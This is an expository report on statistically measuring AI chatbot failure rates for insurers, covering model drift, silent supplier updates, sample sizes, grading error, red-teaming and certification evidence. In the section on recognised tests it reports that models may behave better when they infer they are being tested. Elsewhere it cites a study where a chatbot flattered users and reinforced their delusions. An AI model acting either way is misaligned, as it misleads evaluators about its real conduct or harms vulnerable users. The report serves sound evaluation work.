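Agents also fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) had agents attempt each analytical task three times and recorded how many tasks an agent got right at least once (pass@3) and how many it got right all three times (pass^3). For GPT-6 Astra, the two figures were equal on one category of task, so it got each of those tasks either right every time or wrong every time. On another category, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero and the best reached 0.111, and retrying did not help because the failures recurred.

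Two chatbots can have the same 1% failure rate for different reasons. One always gets the same 1% of questions wrong, while the other has a 1% chance of getting any given question wrong. Asking each question once exposes the first chatbot's faults, provided the test includes the questions it gets wrong, and those faults can then be repaired. The second chatbot will answer nearly every question correctly in such a test, even though it can fail on any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* offers a measure called outcome consistency, which distinguishes these cases by comparing the variation between runs with the maximum possible at the system's accuracy.

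Determinism still lets an investigator replay a disputed conversation exactly, and it lets a developer attribute a changed answer to an update instead of to chance. It helps the insurer little, because the next customer will word the question differently. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether. A milder version of its argument is easy to accept, because a tester who sees only the top-scoring answer cannot tell whether a wrong answer scored almost as high.

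### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the best-known study of change over time, Chen and colleagues gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts on eight tasks. Some of GPT-4's results rose sharply between the two versions, and others fell sharply.

| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
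| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Answering multi-step questions with a search tool | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

Part of any such difference may be noise. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model to see how much they differ by chance. Chen and colleagues had done something similar for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey. Between March and June, 27% of the opinions it gave changed, far more than the 2.8% and 7.0% that changed between runs of the same version.

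On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones. A retailer whose system changed in this way could report almost the same failure rate while different customers received wrong answers.

The main objection came from *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. The study's first version counted code as a failure if it did not run as delivered, and the June GPT-4 had started wrapping its code in formatting marks. The prime-number test had a worse flaw, because all 500 numbers were prime and the right answer was always yes. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the result as a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that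 the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", without either doing the arithmetic.

According to AI as Normal Technology, Chen and colleagues revised the study in August 2023 in response, and the table above gives the revised figures. The March version still scores clearly higher on the primes test with composites included, but the new composites were fairly easy. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in a range, many of them even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any with a small factor. Removing the extra text completely reversed the code result.

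The objection is right about capability, meaning what a model can do with a suitable prompt. There was no good evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable. But its behaviour, which is what customers experience, had changed a lot. Software that expected bare code in March would have broken in June, even though the code itself had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about products that companies build on such models.

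### Changes behind a fixed name

OpenAI had at least dated those two versions, but suppliers can also change a model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that with ordinary software, a company chooses when to adopt a new version of a component and can test it first. With a rented model, the supplier may alter the model, its safety rules or the servers without changing the address that customers use.

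Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured how often endpoints change. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to its first token. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for lasting jumps well beyond an endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected models whose weights are public, where a customer might expect the most stability. When the researchers asked suppliers about some of the changes, two replied but would not give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

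Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. The method can detect a single step of extra training, so some of these changes may have made no practical difference, and it cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. But one change was large. Together AI, a supplier, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. It announced this in a public changelog, and a retailer would have had to read that changelog to learn of the change.

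In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In August 2025, the model behind the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as good behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at newer models, but the August figures came from an earlier benchmark, so differences between the two test runs may explain part of the gap. The older ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both months.

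Kirgis and colleagues conclude that testing such models is "practically for naught". This goes too far, since one of their two models remained stable, but the August result for the other was badly wrong by October. They also found that testers can easily measure the wrong version. ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ordinary chat window as through the API, where most researchers test.

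### Edited prompts and settings

A system can change a good deal even if its model does not. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that its work had deteriorated. Willison (2026), summarising Anthropic's account, attributes the problems to the software around the models rather than the models themselves. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Later that month it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. An edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, also reduced quality by 3%.

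Anthropic's own tests caught none of this. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public and that the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop. Anthropic has since promised broader tests for every change to the system prompt. An insurer that lets the retailer skip independent tests after "small" edits should consider this case, because Anthropic has far more testing expertise than the retailer and still misjudged which edits were small.

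Settings can also determine what a test can find. Kaplan gave a small reasoning model extra training on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested it for traits such as self-interest and willingness to help with harmful requests. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately in small models, so it may be rare in commercial ones. But companies do turn reasoning down to save money, and a retailer that does so is using a version its earlier tests didn't cover.

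### Changes in what customers ask

The failure rate can also rise while the system stays the same. One cause is distribution shift, a change after testing in the inputs a system receives or in the right answers to them. Suppose the chatbot gets 0.5% of routine refund questions wrong and 5.5% of questions about gifts without a receipt. If the gift questions make up 10% of the total, the overall failure rate is 1%. If their share rises to 40% in January, the overall rate rises to 2.5%. A change in the right answers can have a quicker effect. If the retailer shortened its return period to 14 days and forgot to update the chatbot, the answer "30 days" would immediately be wrong.

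*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts such shifts in the same class of failure as silent supplier updates. Neither triggers an error-rate alarm, and operators can take from a day to several weeks to notice. The retailer can handle the January questions by testing each type separately and recalculating the average as the mix changes. After a silent update, however, the retailer has to run the tests again, because the rate for every type may have changed.

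### What happens to the evidence

Suppose the retailer measured a failure rate of 1% in March and then one of these changes occurred.

| Change | Who causes it | Is there a new version? | What happens to the March result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The retailer | Yes | It describes a system no longer in use |
| Edited prompt, setting or safeguard | The retailer | Yes | It may still be roughly right, but nobody knows without a new test |
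| Different model behind the same name | The supplier | Yes, although the retailer's records may show the old one | It looks current and may be wrong |
| Distribution shift | Customers, or a change of policy | No | It is right for the March mix of questions and answers, and may be wrong for today's |

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate stays valid in all four cases and does not show whether the new rate is 1% or 3%. It offers some reassurance about changes the retailer makes itself, because an auditor can ask for the test behind any recorded update.

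It offers much less when the supplier makes the change, since a silent update leaves no file for the auditor to pick. The retailer could reduce this gap with a contract clause requiring the supplier to give notice of changes, and an auditor could check for that clause. The retailer could also watch for changes itself. Where the supplier discloses token probabilities, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues put the cost of hourly checks with their method at 14 cents a year per endpoint. An alarm would warn the retailer that the March figure may no longer hold, but the retailer would have to test the chatbot again to find the new failure rate.

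## How many test runs support a claim about a failure rate

After a change, the retailer has to test its chatbot again, and the number of runs it needs depends mainly on how low a failure rate it wants to claim. About 300 runs without a failure support a claim of fewer than 1 wrong answer in 100, and about 3,000 support a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask, and that the grading is correct, and in practice these assumptions cause more problems than the calculation does.

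### A test without failures

Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is p, and testers run it once on each of n questions that they pick at random from customers' questions. Each run goes right with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them go right is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, a test of 100 questions would come out clean 37% of the time, so a clean test of that size is no reason to rule out 1%. By convention, testers rule out any rate at which a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is called the 95% upper bound, and it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

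p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a given side effect. The bound is close to 3/n unless the test is tiny, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

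Solving for n gives the number of test runs needed. Kaur gives 299 failure-free runs for a rate below 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives about three billion failure-free runs for a rate below 1 in a billion.

The same paper describes a way to support a low failure rate with fewer test runs when part of a program can be proven correct. If the model handles only a share w of the inputs, and proven code handles the rest, the overall failure rate is w times the model's own rate. Suppose fixed code answers 90% of refund questions and the retailer can prove that code correct. The model could then fail on 1 in 100 of the remaining questions and the overall rate would still be 1 in 1,000, so 299 clean runs on those questions would be enough, instead of 2,995. This is probably the most practical way to support a very low rate,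 although it means using the language model less.

The strength of the evidence from a clean test also depends on which failure rates the insurer is choosing between. Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A clean result on 520 prompts is almost 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so an insurer who was unsure between those two rates would be nearly as unsure after the test.

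### When some runs fail

The exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. If x of n runs fail, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which x or fewer failures would happen 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to x

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With x = 0, the formula reduces to the one for a clean test. If the chatbot gets 11 of 1,000 questions wrong, the upper bound is about 1.8%. A two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error in each direction, runs from 0.55% to 1.96%. The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly double the 1% that the retailer wants to report.

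The number of runs needed to support a limit on the failure rate grows quickly as the observed rate gets close to that limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026) points out for systems trained by trial and error. An observed failure rate of 1.1% supports a limit of 2% after 1,000 runs, but it would take more than 30,000 runs to support a limit of 1.2%.

A zero-failure test needs the fewest runs to support a given claim, but a good chatbot will often fail it, so a company may still prefer a test that allows some failures. The next table shows this for a claim of fewer than 1 wrong answer in 1,000, when the chatbot's true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the claimed limit.

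| Failures allowed | Runs needed (about) | Chance that this chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% |

The retailer has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and then continues to 4,740, hoping to see no more. A chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass this two-step test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *CORE-RL* recommends adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible, which saves money but requires a bound that accounts for checking the results early. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses a bound that stays valid no matter when the tester stops, but the interval is somewhat wider.

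Repeating the whole test until it comes out clean is worse. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, each 2,995-run test has a 5% chance of coming out clean, so ten tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one clean result to send to the insurer. The statistics in the report would look perfect, but an auditor could catch the repetition by comparing the report with the retailer's log of all its tests. This is one of the better reasons for an insurer to want an audit as well as a test.

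### Running the same questions again

Running a question is cheaper than writing one, so testers are tempted to run a few questions many times. This adds less than it seems to, because runs of the same question tend to go the same way. The within-item correlation, r, measures how strongly. It is 0 if a failure on one run of a question reveals nothing about the other runs, and 1 if all runs of a question always have the same result. With m test items and k runs of each, the effective sample size is

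mk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would estimate the failure rate equally well. With 300 questions, 10 runs of each and a correlation of r = 0.5 between runs of the same question, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000/5.5, or about 545, independent runs. More repeats would hardly help, since the effective sample size can never exceed the number of questions divided by r, which is 600 here.

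The two chatbots from the previous section are the extreme cases. The one with repeatable faults has an r of 1, so its 3,000 runs count as 300. All 3,000 runs count for the other, which can fail on any question and has an r of 0.

Real systems fall in between. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI models on two sets of research and reasoning questions, mostly 64 times per question, and found correlations of about 0.30 to 0.77 between answers to the same question. The models got between 7% and 77% of the answers right, so these correlations may not apply to a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied which people language models mention by name. Its 2,400 answers to 120 prompts had a correlation of 0.258, so they counted as 407 independent answers.

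Mustahsan and colleagues also show that a fixed number of runs estimates the rate most precisely when spread over as many questions as possible. The variance due to differences between questions shrinks only with more questions, while the variance due to variation between runs depends only on the total number of runs. In their example, 100 questions with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each.

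Nobody can estimate r from a test in which no run fails, because the results don't vary between questions or between runs. If all 3,000 runs are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% assuming r is 0 and 1% assuming r is 1. A cautious insurer would count the 300 questions and ignore the repeats. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size of 545 into the formula for a clean test, because it comes from an approximation about variances and is not a count of real trials. Kaur instead recommends models that let the failure rate differ from question to question, such as the beta-binomial, but with a clean test these also need a value of r from another source.

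Published results often omit the information readers need to make the correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting by prompt gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would face.

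Repeats do count in full if the aim is to measure how well a system does on the 300 test items themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this benchmark accuracy. Generalized accuracy covers the wider set of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* on its publication AI 800-3 shows that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An insurer needs generalized accuracy, because customers will ask questions that are not among the retailer's 300.

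### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An AI system can look far more reliable in a test report that uses pass@k (at least one success in k runs) than in one that uses pass^k (success in all k). If runs are independent, a chatbot that is right 99% of the time is practically certain to succeed at least once in 100 runs, but its chance of succeeding in all 100 is only 0.99^100, or about 37%. The gap is wide even for small k. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance of at least one success in five runs and a 17% chance of succeeding in all five.

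Counting the best of several attempts makes sense for a programmer who can check each one and keep the one that works. It doesn't suit a customer with a refund question, because nobody checks several answers and picks the correct one for them. Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, suits a client that relies on a long series of correct answers, such as a firm that sends the chatbot 100 claims in one batch. An insurer that pays for each wrong answer needs only the average failure rate over all runs. A reported success rate is almost useless if the report doesn't state which of these three measures it uses.

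*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser and colleagues) measured how far 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, were from succeeding every time. Each model ran five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of which simulates customer service, with agents that issue refunds and change bookings. All the models often failed at tasks they could sometimes solve, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. In the customer-service test, the most common rule violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

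### Detecting a worse version

A different calculation applies when the retailer wants to know whether an update has made the chatbot worse. It has to compare two measured rates, and both are uncertain. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the standard formula for the number of runs per version is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates and p̄ is their average. A 5% significance level means that the test raises a false alarm 1 time in 20 when nothing has changed. A power of 80% means that it misses 1 in 5 real changes of the given size. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 runs per version. Smaller changes need far more. Kaur calculates 4,670 runs per version for a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 163,000.

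Much of this is old statistics that AI testers have only recently adopted. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), published by Anthropic, set out error formulas for language-model tests and gave advice on repeated sampling. *GYROval* (2026) cites that paper's calculation that about 1,000 items are typically needed to detect a difference of three percentage points with 80% power. Many public test sets are smaller than that. According to Kaur, testing with AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a 22.6% chance of detecting a halving of a 1% failure rate, yet 520 prompts are enough to show that a single model's rate is below 1%. A developer could therefore have good evidence that its model is safe enough but almost no evidence that it is safer than the previous one.

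Asking both versions the same questions can save many runs. McNemar's test then compares the questions on which the two versions differ. If an update breaks the answers to 1.1% of questions and repairs 0.1%, about 940 questions would be enough to detect the rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. The saving shrinks if the update repairs many old errors while making new ones.

A retailer that edits its prompt every week and checks each of 50 updates with 2,300 new runs would need about 115,000 graded answers a year. It could also expect two or three false alarms, half of them suggesting an improvement. It seems more sensible to run a short test after each edit to catch disasters, and a full test every few months or after a change of model. But the short test would often miss a doubling of the failure rate, so the retailer should not tell the insurer that it can reliably detect one.

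### Questions that customers do not ask

These calculations apply only to questions like the ones in the test. A chatbot can answer every test question correctly, however many there are, and still fail on a type of question that the testers left out. In the earlier example, a very large test that left out questions about gifts would give a failure rate of 0.5%, with a narrow interval around it, when the true rate was 1%.

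Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real queries. This shows that a clean result on such a set supports no claim about ordinary customers. The sets could still be good tests of harmful use, since ordinary queries contain little of it. Their prompts may well resemble what attackers send, but Kaur notes that no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this against.

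Unlike a benchmark designer, the retailer can easily remedy this by drawing test questions at random from last month's conversations. It should keep the customers' spelling and leave missing order numbers out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that most models coped well with technical faults such as failed tool calls, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Tidying up the questions would therefore remove one of the likelier causes of failure from the test.

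### Mistakes in grading

Grading mistakes distort a measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. Suppose another language model grades 3,000 of a chatbot's answers about refunds, of which 30 are wrong. If it flags 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, it will flag 27 wrong answers and about 59 right ones. The measured failure rate will be 2.9%, although the true rate is 1%.

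If the retailer knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives a corrected failure rate of (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. The accuracy of that result depends on the error rates used in the formula. If the retailer estimated the false-alarm rate from 500 answers that people had confirmed were right, 10 of which the grader had rejected, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 3.6%. The corrected failure rate could then be from zero to about 2%, even before allowing for chance in the 3,000 runs.

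For rare failures it is better to have a person check everything the grader flags, which here means 86 answers instead of 3,000. That removes the false alarms but doesn't find the three wrong answers the grader missed. The retailer can estimate how many wrong answers the grader misses by planting, say, 200 among those it sends for grading, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

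Asking the same grader repeatedly is a poor substitute for this. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. The ratings were so strongly correlated that, in the median of 42 settings, treating them as independent understated the standard error by a factor of about 2.7. At that level of correlation, ten ratings give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The likely reason, given in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), is that repeated answers from one model may share the same systematic errors, such as misreading a refund policy the same way each time.

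People also make mistakes, including those who write the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. All the models were markedly more accurate on the corrected set. An error of that size would be much larger than any failure rate an insurer is likely to accept.

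### Users who attack the system

The average failure rate on a random sample of ordinary questions does not predict losses from users who are trying to make the chatbot fail. Someone who wants an undeserved refund can keep trying, and at a 1% failure rate per attempt, they have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Once a trick works, others can copy it.

In red-teaming, testers imitate attackers by looking for inputs that make a system fail. A skilled tester adapts each attempt to the last reply, so the attempts are not independent. Kaur argues that a campaign of 100 such attempts counts as one trial, and that treating it as 100 is the most likely way to misuse the statistics in the tester's favour.

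A single red-team campaign can still provide strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of robust ones. If it fails to break a system, the evidence favours that system being robust by 9 to 1. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean runs to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of robust systems, five failed campaigns in a row provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign. An insurer reading a red-team report should therefore ask how often the same testers break a system with a known weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference systems and almost never publish the results.

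### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A test also overstates performance if the model saw the questions in training, which can happen with public benchmarks, or looks up the answers online during the test. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions or answers private, turning off internet access that the task does not need, and checking the records of runs for cheating. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

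The retailer's test questions are more likely to leak through its own staff. If they adjust the prompt until the chatbot passes the test questions, the result no longer shows how it handles new ones. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests that testers use 70–80% of the items for adjustments and hold back 20–30% for the final test. With 3,000 questions, that leaves 600 to 900 for the final test. If the chatbot passes them all, the retailer can only claim a failure rate below 0.5% with 600 questions, or below 0.33% with 900. The network adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. A retailer that needs to show a low failure rate should hold back most of its questions.

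A model may also behave better because something in the input suggests that it is being tested. The network advises testers to report any signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring silent recognition is an open research problem. Kaur argues that if a model behaves well because it infers that it is being tested, everything the testers observe depends on that one choice of behaviour, which limits what any number of runs can reveal about the model in real use.

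Neither source measures how much recognising a test changes failure rates, and for refund questions the effect may be small. The retailer can check by grading a random sample of live conversations and comparing the result with its test. With about 2,300 conversations and as many test runs, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% failure rate in testing and a 2% rate in use. Live samples also avoid leaked and unrepresentative questions, which makes them the best evidence an insurer can get about a version already in service. They cannot replace a test before release, because they reveal wrong answers only after customers have received them.

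### What a test costs

The price of running a language model has fallen so far that it hardly matters for a test of short answers. Suppose each chatbot answer costs 1 cent to produce, and a person paid 30 euros an hour takes ten minutes to write a good question with its correct answer and two minutes to grade the chatbot's answer. A test of 3,000 questions then costs 30 euros for the runs, 3,000 for grading and 15,000 for writing the questions. Another 90% fall in the price of running the model would save the retailer 27 euros out of about 18,000.

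This changes the advice about repeats. More questions beat more runs when the number of runs is fixed, but here the limit is money. If r is 0.5, a budget of 18,000 euros for writing and grading buys:

- 3,000 questions with one run each, an effective sample of 3,000
- 2,571 questions with two runs each, an effective sample of about 3,430
- 1,200 questions with ten runs each, an effective sample of about 2,180.

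Two runs per question are slightly better than one, and ten are clearly worse. If the retailer takes its questions from past conversations instead of writing them, one run per question is best.

A model grader cuts the cost of grading, but people still have to check its work, and the cost of their time does not fall with the price of computing. For long tasks, computing costs can also limit the number of runs. Because of these costs, Mustahsan and colleagues cut their repeats from 64 to 8 for an agent that carries out lengthy research, and tested most of their models on only 50 of the 824 questions in one benchmark. A retailer whose agent takes 20 steps to issue a refund may face some of the same pressure, though less each year as computing gets cheaper.

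### Current guidance

NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models, in January 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft distinguishes variation caused by sampling a model's outputs from variation caused by the choice of test items, and it treats the number of runs per item largely as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues instead that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and that reports should cover the worst outcomes as well as the average.

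The objection is right if testers want to learn whether failures are repeatable, and therefore easier to repair. It is weaker for an insurer who wants only the overall failure rate, because asking new questions usually reveals more about that rate than repeating old ones. The request to report worst outcomes is harder to dispute, because two chatbots with the same failure rate can make very different mistakes.

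AI 800-3, which followed in February 2026, recommends that testers state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and on what assumptions. It also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. These often give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions. In one of NIST's examples, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one on reading tables and one on logical fallacies. Results on the table tasks varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than results on the logical fallacy tasks. In August 2026 NIST announced AI 200-2, a broader draft on assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

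The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework fits Bayesian models with several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subjects. The institute recommends it particularly when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. The framework can help in comparing expensive agents, but it cannot by itself show that failures are rare. Twenty runs without a failure give an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, and any lower figure has to come from the Bayesian model's assumptions or from other data. The institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a second framework, which assesses the reliability of model graders while answering the evaluation's main question.

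Both countries belong to the International Network, whose guidance is the closest they have to a common position. Under this guidance, testers should use power analysis to choose the number of items where possible, run each item several times, report standard errors or intervals, and check model graders against human judgement on a representative sample. They should also keep full records of inputs and outputs, with the model version and settings. The guidance does not set a minimum number of runs or cover how to interpret results. An insurer that wants evidence for a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore has to specify the number of runs in its own requirements, along with the source of the questions and the grading method.

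## Whether certified organisations perform better: evidence from older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, so there is not yet a long record of whether certified organisations' AI systems fail less often. Research on holding AI developers to account also offers little evidence of results. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of applications built on large language models and found that researchers mostly argue for accountability measures without measuring their effects. The standards for quality, workplace safety, the environment and information security have a longer record, and the best evidence from it suggests that certification can moderately reduce workplace injuries. The evidence is much weaker for information security, which is closer to AI.

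Certified organisations may perform better than others because certification improves them (an effect) or because better organisations are more likely to seek certificates (selection). An insurer can use either. If careful companies tend to get certified, the insurer can use certificates to identify customers who cost less to insure, even if the audit changes nothing. But a discount for certified companies gives careless ones a reason to get certified too, which can make certificates less useful for this. A regulator considering compulsory certification needs evidence of an effect, because a certificate that everyone must hold can't distinguish better organisations from worse ones.

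### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing occupational health and safety before ISO 45001, which builds on it. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the largest certification bodies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It found that certification had an effect, but also that workplaces seeking certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, which describes a 2021 version of the research, each additional injury case was associated with a 21% lower chance of adopting the standard.

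Viswanathan and colleagues paired certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification reduced all injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. These estimates exclude any decline that also occurred at the uncertified workplaces. For example, if two similar factories each start with 10 injuries a year and the uncertified one falls to 8.75, a 20% reduction means that the certified one falls to 7.

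This is the strongest evidence for certification in any of these fields, but it does not come from an experiment. A new safety-minded manager might both apply for the certificate and fix the machines, and the estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of those repairs. Employers also report their own injury figures, so if certified workplaces keep more careful records, the true effect could be larger than 20%.

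Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found better safety after certification among 211 manufacturers listed on US stock markets. They used an event study, which compares each firm's results around the time of certification with those expected without it. The gains were larger at firms with more complex and more tightly coupled operations, "tightly coupled" meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. This is mildly encouraging for companies that run complicated AI agents, though the parts of a factory are coupled very differently from those of a chatbot.

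*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters of ISO 9001, the quality standard, with matched non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. In the data used for matching, only about 0.6% of firms adopted the standard in a given year. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their injury costs did not.

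The survival result is impressive, but firms that expect to grow may be the ones that pay for a certificate, and matching cannot fully account for expectations that nobody recorded. The study measured how employers and employees fared, not defects in the companies' products, so an insurer can learn little from it about whether ISO 9001 reduces those defects.

Results were worse in Spain, where *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 counted as certified.

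| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The only statistically significant difference was in fatal accidents, which were more common at certified firms. The survey covered firms at a single point in time, so it cannot show what certification changed. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that firms in more dangerous sectors were more likely to hold certificates, which probably explains much of the difference. The number of certified firms also looks high for a sample in which most firms had fewer than 50 employees. The researchers checked managers' answers against outside data only when they could, so some managers may have claimed a certificate they didn't have.

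The apparently conflicting American and Spanish findings on selection can both be true if dangerous sectors certify more and, within each sector, safer firms certify more. Suppose certified builders have 80 accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified builders 100, while certified offices have 8 and uncertified offices 10. If builders make up 80% of certified firms and 20% of uncertified ones, the averages are 65.6 for certified firms and 28 for the rest. Certified firms look more than twice as dangerous, although they have 20% fewer accidents per employee in both sectors. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI, because a company whose AI handles refunds or medical advice has more reason to get certified than one whose AI sorts holiday photos.

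### Certificates without the practice

In a 2005 study of more than 3,700 US facilities, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, complied better with government regulations. They addressed selection by jointly modelling each facility's decision to get certified and its later compliance. This approach needs a factor that affects compliance only through the decision to get certified. Such factors are hard to find, so the result deserves somewhat less confidence than the injury study's.

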